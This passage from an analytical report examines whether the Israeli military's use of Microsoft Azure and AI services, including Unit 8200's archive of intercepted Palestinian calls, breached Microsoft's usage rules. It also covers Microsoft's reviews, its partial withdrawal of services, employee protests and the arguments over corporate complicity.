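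Neither the Acceptable Use Policy of February 2025 nor the AI code of April 2025 contains the phrase "mass surveillance". Microsoft presumably derives its ban on mass surveillance from the rule about the rights of others and, for AI services, from the clauses on surveillance. The June wording mentions mass surveillance only as an example, so it does not withdraw the ban on harm. But it moves attention from that ban, which could prohibit any help with a strike, to one that Microsoft had already enforced.

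### All harm or only unlawful harm

Taken literally, the AI code prohibits any help with a strike, even a lawful attack on a Hamas fighter, because the strike harms a person. The text supports this reading fairly well, because the code separately prohibits affecting people in ways "otherwise prohibited by law", and another clause covers "unlawful" tracking and surveillance. If the harm clause covered only illegal harm, it would add little to these prohibitions.

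Taken literally, the rule would ban too much. A company that uses Azure's AI to take a rival's customers harms an organisation, and a bank that uses it to process repossessions harms individuals. Microsoft also sells to armies, and in a promotional article it recommended Azure OpenAI to "defense and intelligence professionals" for tasks that included language translation. In April 2025, Microsoft (2025) offered US government customers help in building "next-generation military and national security capabilities". Since the company advertised to military customers, it probably did not mean to forbid every contribution to fighting.

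The narrower reading, under which only unlawful harm is a breach, therefore fits Microsoft's business better, although the literal reading is closer to the code's wording. In practice Microsoft's own interpretation matters most, because the code lets it withdraw access "at Microsoft's sole discretion". Neither of its summaries makes clear which reading it uses. In its May 2025 statement, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed anyone in Gaza, so it did not have to say whether lawful harm would have been acceptable.

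The two readings lead to different results in four kinds of work that the military did or reportedly did.

| Use | If the rules forbid all harm | If they forbid only unlawful harm |
|---|---|---|
| Translating an intercepted call | Breach if the translation could contribute to a strike | Allowed unless the interception or the resulting strike is unlawful |
| Searching a transcript for directions to a house | Breach if the aim is to attack someone there | Allowed if the attack would be lawful |
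| Storing a population's calls | Breach if the loss of privacy counts as harm, or if the calls contribute to strikes | Breach if the collection is illegal or violates people's rights |
| Helping to find hostages | Breach if the rescue could injure anyone | Allowed if the rescue is lawful |

A translated call may lead to a strike, an arrest or nothing, so whether translation breaches the harm clause depends on what happens later. The clause on "ongoing surveillance" applies whatever the outcome. It requires the monitored person's consent and, unlike the neighbouring clause on tracking, has no exception for lawful surveillance. Intelligence agencies do not ask the people they monitor for consent, so the clause as written would prohibit using Microsoft's AI to follow a suspect's calls over time, even under a court order. It is the clearest textual ground for alleging a breach, but it bans so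 much ordinary intelligence work that Microsoft may never have meant to apply it literally to government customers.

**Searching for directions.** Of the four uses, this is the closest to a strike. On the narrower reading, the answer depends on whether the person in the house is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Neither can be determined from the search alone, so one of two identical searches could break the rules while the other complied. Both readings require human oversight. An officer who checks the result and decides independently would meet this requirement, but a check of under a minute, as some media reports describe, might not count as "appropriate".

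The relevant rule for mass storage of calls is the one about the rights of others, which does not specify whose law defines those rights. Israel could argue that its own law permits the collection for security purposes. International human rights law requires intrusions on privacy to be necessary and proportionate, and indiscriminate recording of a population would be hard to justify under that standard. In August 2025, Microsoft said that its standard terms prohibit storing calls obtained through broad or mass surveillance of civilians. This is the only one of the four uses that Microsoft has publicly described as prohibited, and the prohibition applies whether or not the calls are linked to a strike.

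Microsoft says it gave the Israeli government limited emergency support to help rescue hostages in the weeks after 7 October, approving some requests and refusing others. A rescue raid can kill guards and bystanders, so a literal reading of Microsoft's rules could forbid this support. But Microsoft described it as special access "beyond the terms of our commercial agreements", which could mean extra services, an exemption from the usual restrictions, or both. The approvals are therefore poor evidence of how Microsoft interprets its standard rules. Microsoft's account does suggest that it could review a government's requests one at a time during a war, and refuse some.

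## What Microsoft could know, what it found and what it owed

To enforce its rules, Microsoft has to know how customers use its services. In May 2025, September 2025 and June 2026, it reported what it had learned about the Israeli military's use. Those statements are easy to misread, because finding no evidence of harm does not show that there was none.

When a review finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the review was to find something if it was there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a product contributed to airstrikes. If reviewers who would detect a contribution 90 percent of the time find nothing, that probability should fall to about 9 percent. If they would detect it only 10 percent of the time, it should fall to about 47 percent.

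### The denial of May 2025

On 15 May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, Microsoft said it had found no evidence to date that its Azure and AI technologies had been used "to target or harm people" in Gaza, and no breach of its terms by the ministry. An outside firm did some of the fact-finding, but Microsoft did not name the firm or publish its report. Microsoft would not say whether it or the firm had consulted the Israeli military, according to *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025).

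Microsoft argued that armies typically use their own or defence contractors' software for this kind of surveillance and operations, and that it had supplied no such software to the ministry. This is compatible with the AP investigation, which reported that the targeting systems belonged to the military, which could check material from Azure against them.

Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other suppliers' clouds. The first gap is serious because about a third of the purchases in the leaked documents were for air-gapped systems.

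No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees who oppose the Israeli contracts, called the statement "filled with both lies and contradictions", according to eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?* (2025). Hossam Nasr, an organiser whom Microsoft had fired, objected that the company denied any harm while admitting that it could not see how the military used its technology. Microsoft did not strictly contradict itself, because it had said only that it found no evidence of harm, but the limit Nasr pointed to made that finding weak. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed "a little bit of transparency" and asked how the military was using Microsoft's products on its own servers.

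### The archive of Palestinian phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had used Azure since 2022 to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, millions of them a day. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. Previously the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. With Azure it could record the wider population and decide later whose calls to play back. It typically kept calls for about a month, according to sources in the Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*.

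By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, which the reporters equated to about 200 million hours of audio. The audio figure is a conversion from storage size, and the reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. At the audio quality the conversion implies, a month of calls, at a million two-minute calls an hour, would fill only about an eighth of that storage. The rest could be calls that the unit kept for longer, or other data.

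Three sources from the unit said the archive had helped prepare deadly airstrikes. Officers reportedly used it to research and identify targets in Gaza. When they planned to strike someone in a crowded area, one source said, they examined the calls of people nearby. The source's published account does not make clear whether they did this to spare the neighbours or to learn more about the target.

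These accounts considerably strengthen the evidence that Azure was used in targeting. The AP relied on one officer's description of what the systems allowed, while these sources described what officers did. But all three sources are anonymous, neither article ties the archive to a particular strike, and storing recordings is different from having a commercial AI model propose a target.

Several sources said the archive had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives. Others said officers searched it for grounds to arrest people in the West Bank, or to blackmail them. The IDF replied that it operates under international law. After publication it also said that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's acknowledgement in May that it sold the ministry Azure services.

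In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle. According to leaked internal records seen by the Guardian, Nadella supported gradually moving up to 70 percent of the unit's data to Azure. Sariel spoke of "sensitive workloads" and does not appear to have mentioned phone calls. Microsoft says that Nadella attended only the last ten minutes and that nobody discussed what the data contained.

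The documents suggest that engineers further down the company understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. Some of Microsoft's staff in Israel were veterans of Unit 8200 and appear to have known what the unit hoped to achieve. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," an intelligence source said. Microsoft maintained that it had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians through its services, but its Israeli subsidiary could have known even if its headquarters did not.

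### The partial withdrawal of September 2025

On 15 August 2025 Microsoft announced a formal review by the law firm Covington and Burling. Six weeks later its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Smith said in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including information about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He did not name the unit or say which elements the evidence supported. But Microsoft privately told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms of service, according to sources who spoke to Davies and Abraham.

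Smith set out two principles for the review: that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and that it does not open customers' content in this type of investigation. The reviewers therefore worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Such records can show how much storage a customer used and where, and emails may show what employees thought the customer was storing. They are unlikely to show whether an officer played back a call before a strike.

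The second principle is reasonable because hospitals, banks and newspapers also keep files on Azure, and they need to trust that Microsoft won't read them whenever somebody makes an accusation. But customer privacy does not explain why the first review missed the archive. The recordings were on Azure, outside both blind spots Microsoft had named in May, and the second team found its evidence in the company's own records. If the first team could overlook storage on this scale, it could easily have overlooked a contribution to targeting, which would leave much fainter traces in those records. The second team did know where to look from the Guardian's reporting, and Smith thanked the newspaper for drawing on sources with information that Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments.

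The withdrawal may have had little effect on the archive. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources told Davies and Abraham that it planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. Amazon and the IDF did not respond to the Guardian's questions. An Israeli security official told the AP that Microsoft's move would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the IDF. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) notes that military officials told Israeli outlets the unit had backed up its data in advance.

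The Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom (2025) reported instead that the unit had lost large-scale processing and AI analysis tools, and that switching suppliers would take time. The unit could have kept all its recordings and still needed to rebuild the tools for analysing them. Officials also had an obvious reason to play down the disruption. Microsoft would not tell the AP how it would prevent the same work from moving to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

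### Microsoft Israel and the closing report

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli subsidiary, was stepping down, and praised the subsidiary's growth. According to Globes, he left after investigators from global management came to Israel and questioned him about a claim that local managers had not been fully transparent about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft France took charge of the office. The National (2026) reported that No Azure for Apartheid accused Microsoft of trying to "scapegoat one or a handful of individuals".

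Microsoft has not confirmed the reason for the departure. If Globes is right, its account helps explain why the first review, which depended on staff interviews, failed. The review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least", according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business.

Microsoft published its closing report in June 2026. Covington had finished its work and its factual findings "remain the same". The company committed itself to five steps:

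- Improve the human rights review that it carries out before signing national security contracts.
- Review its oversight of employees with security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
- Periodically review its policies on acceptable use and national security, and how it applies them when circumstances change.
- Give employees more guidance on those policies and on when to raise a question with superiors.
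- Give employees more ways to report concerns, including an anonymous channel that it had opened in November 2025.

The step on security clearances most directly addresses what seems to have gone wrong. An employee with an Israeli clearance may know what a military customer is doing but be legally barred from telling headquarters. People familiar with the inquiry said it had examined "conflicting loyalties" among staff in Tel Aviv, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*. But none of the steps has a deadline or changes the rule against opening customers' content. Microsoft will still depend on its business records, employees who speak up and outsiders to learn what its customers are doing.

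In August 2025 Microsoft promised to share the review's factual findings with the public. The findings it published in June added little to the two pieces of evidence Smith had already mentioned. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms, but did not report the ministry's answer. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft also did not mention the departures in Israel.

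Microsoft also did not say whether the stored calls had helped to select targets. It neither repeated nor withdrew its May 2025 statement that it had found no evidence of harm. Microsoft described the second review as an inquiry into the storage of calls from mass surveillance, so Covington may never have examined targeting. Microsoft's silence is therefore not evidence either way about whether the archive played a part in strikes.

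### Staff pressure or journalism

No Azure for Apartheid began its campaign in 2024. That October Microsoft fired Nasr after he helped organise an unauthorised vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. In April 2025 Ibtihal Aboussad interrupted a speech by Mustafa Suleyman, then the company's head of AI, and called him a war profiteer. Microsoft fired her and another protester, Vaniya Agrawal. Hours before Microsoft's statement in May, the group sent the company a letter signed by 1,515 employees, according to eWeek.

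In August protesters camped on Microsoft's Redmond campus and held a sit-in in Smith's office. The company fired four workers who had taken part in protests, according to *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement by Investor Advocates for Social Justice to fellow shareholders.

In KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026), Nasr says the September cut-off showed that "direct action works". IHRB credits outside journalism and the legal review that followed, not internal criticism. The dates support IHRB's account of what started the process. More than a year of staff protest had not led Microsoft to announce any restriction, but nine days after the Guardian's article it ordered the review that led to one. The sit-in took place after Microsoft ordered the review. The protests may still have affected how quickly Microsoft acted.

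The two forces are also hard to separate because the Guardian's article relied on leaked company documents and sources inside Microsoft. It is not known whether any of those sources belonged to the protest group. Microsoft attributed its first review to concerns from employees and the public about media reports. EFF credits workers, journalists and advocacy groups, which seems fair for the whole period, though the evidence for journalism's influence is strongest in September. Legal risk may also have mattered, since Globes reported that Microsoft feared legal exposure in Europe, where the servers were.

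### The argument that Microsoft was complicit

In late 2025 a coalition of legal groups warned Microsoft that its services to Israel could make it liable for "aiding and abetting" atrocity crimes, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported. The general argument has four premises:

1. Microsoft's services contributed to harm.
2. The harm was unlawful.
3. Microsoft knew this or should have known it.
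4. Microsoft could have withdrawn the services.

The first premise is well supported for surveillance, because Microsoft's own reviewers found evidence for it. For airstrikes, it depends on the anonymous officers' accounts. Help can contribute to an act even if someone else would have provided it. This is a reply to a defender of Microsoft who cites the Israeli claim that losing Azure did no damage, or the source who told +972 Magazine that the unit could have bought its own servers for less.

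Israel rejects the second premise. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) accuses Israeli authorities of war crimes, crimes against humanity and acts of genocide. Even if that is correct, it does not show that the strikes officers prepared with the archive were unlawful, and nobody has published a list of those strikes. The surveillance allegation needs less further evidence, because recording a whole population's calls is itself the alleged violation, whatever officers later did with the recordings.

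How much Microsoft knew depends partly on whose knowledge counts. If the understanding of engineers and managers in Israel is enough, Microsoft knew about the project by about 2022. There is much less evidence that headquarters actually knew before August 2025, so critics who focus on headquarters have to argue that it should have known. They have a good case, because employees had been raising the risk since 2024, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, and a top-secret intelligence archive is unusual material for a commercial cloud. A senior Microsoft source told the Guardian that the company had instructed Israeli defence officials not to use its systems to identify targets for lethal strikes. This suggests that Microsoft had foreseen the danger, though it may have believed the instruction was enough.

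The fourth premise is the easiest to defend, since Microsoft did withdraw some services during the war. It is less clear whether companies should have this power. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University compared Microsoft's terms to a tank manufacturer telling a country how it may use the tanks. Berger thinks courts and internal watchdogs often defer to security agencies, which makes technology companies an important check on surveillance. But he warns that cutting off an agency that has stored sensitive data could endanger public safety and drive governments away from private suppliers.

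### Contributing to harm or being linked to it

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Microsoft endorses but which are not legally binding, distinguish two ways a company can be involved in a customer's abuses. A company contributes to harm if its own conduct helps bring the harm about, and it should then stop and help provide a remedy for the victims. It is directly linked to harm if a customer commits an abuse using its product but the company has not itself contributed. In that case it should use its influence to change the customer's behaviour, and consider ending the relationship if that fails, but it need not provide the remedy itself.

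Microsoft describes its dealings with the ministry as "a standard commercial relationship." This matters because selling the same product to everyone looks more like being linked to harm than contributing to it. The company also says that its work with Unit 8200 was about protecting Israel from cyberattacks, that it offers similar data protections to retailers and banks, and that it did not build or advise on a surveillance system.

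The leaked documents, however, describe a customised, segregated area of Azure and daily contact between Microsoft's engineers and the unit. If the engineers also knew they were providing storage for intercepted calls, Microsoft appears to have contributed to the harm. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complains that the June report does not mention remedy. One would expect that omission from a company that sees itself as, at most, linked to the harm.

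Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, the digital rights group Access Now and others wrote to Microsoft the day after the September cut-off. They welcomed the decision and asked the company to re-examine all its Israeli government contracts and suspend any service that contributed to abuses. In May 2026 a second letter, Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, complained that Microsoft had neither released its findings nor answered the earlier questions. The closing report followed four weeks later.

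Shareholders pressed for an assessment of whether Microsoft's human rights checks work. Their proposal won more than 26 percent of votes in December 2025, according to GeekWire. The board had opposed it, saying the company's existing programme was robust, and the Anti-Defamation League called it an attempt to target Israel. The investors resubmitted it for the annual meeting of 8 December 2026.

Just before that meeting, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning, Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). The groups demanded the full findings, an independent investigation of Israeli government contracts that may contribute to abuses, and an end to any product or service "potentially contributing" to violations of international law. The word "potentially" could extend that last demand beyond Azure to the Windows and Office licences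 that the ministry also buys. Berger had already asked whether a company that objects to a surveillance programme should worry about Word and Excel too, and Microsoft has not said which products it would rule out.
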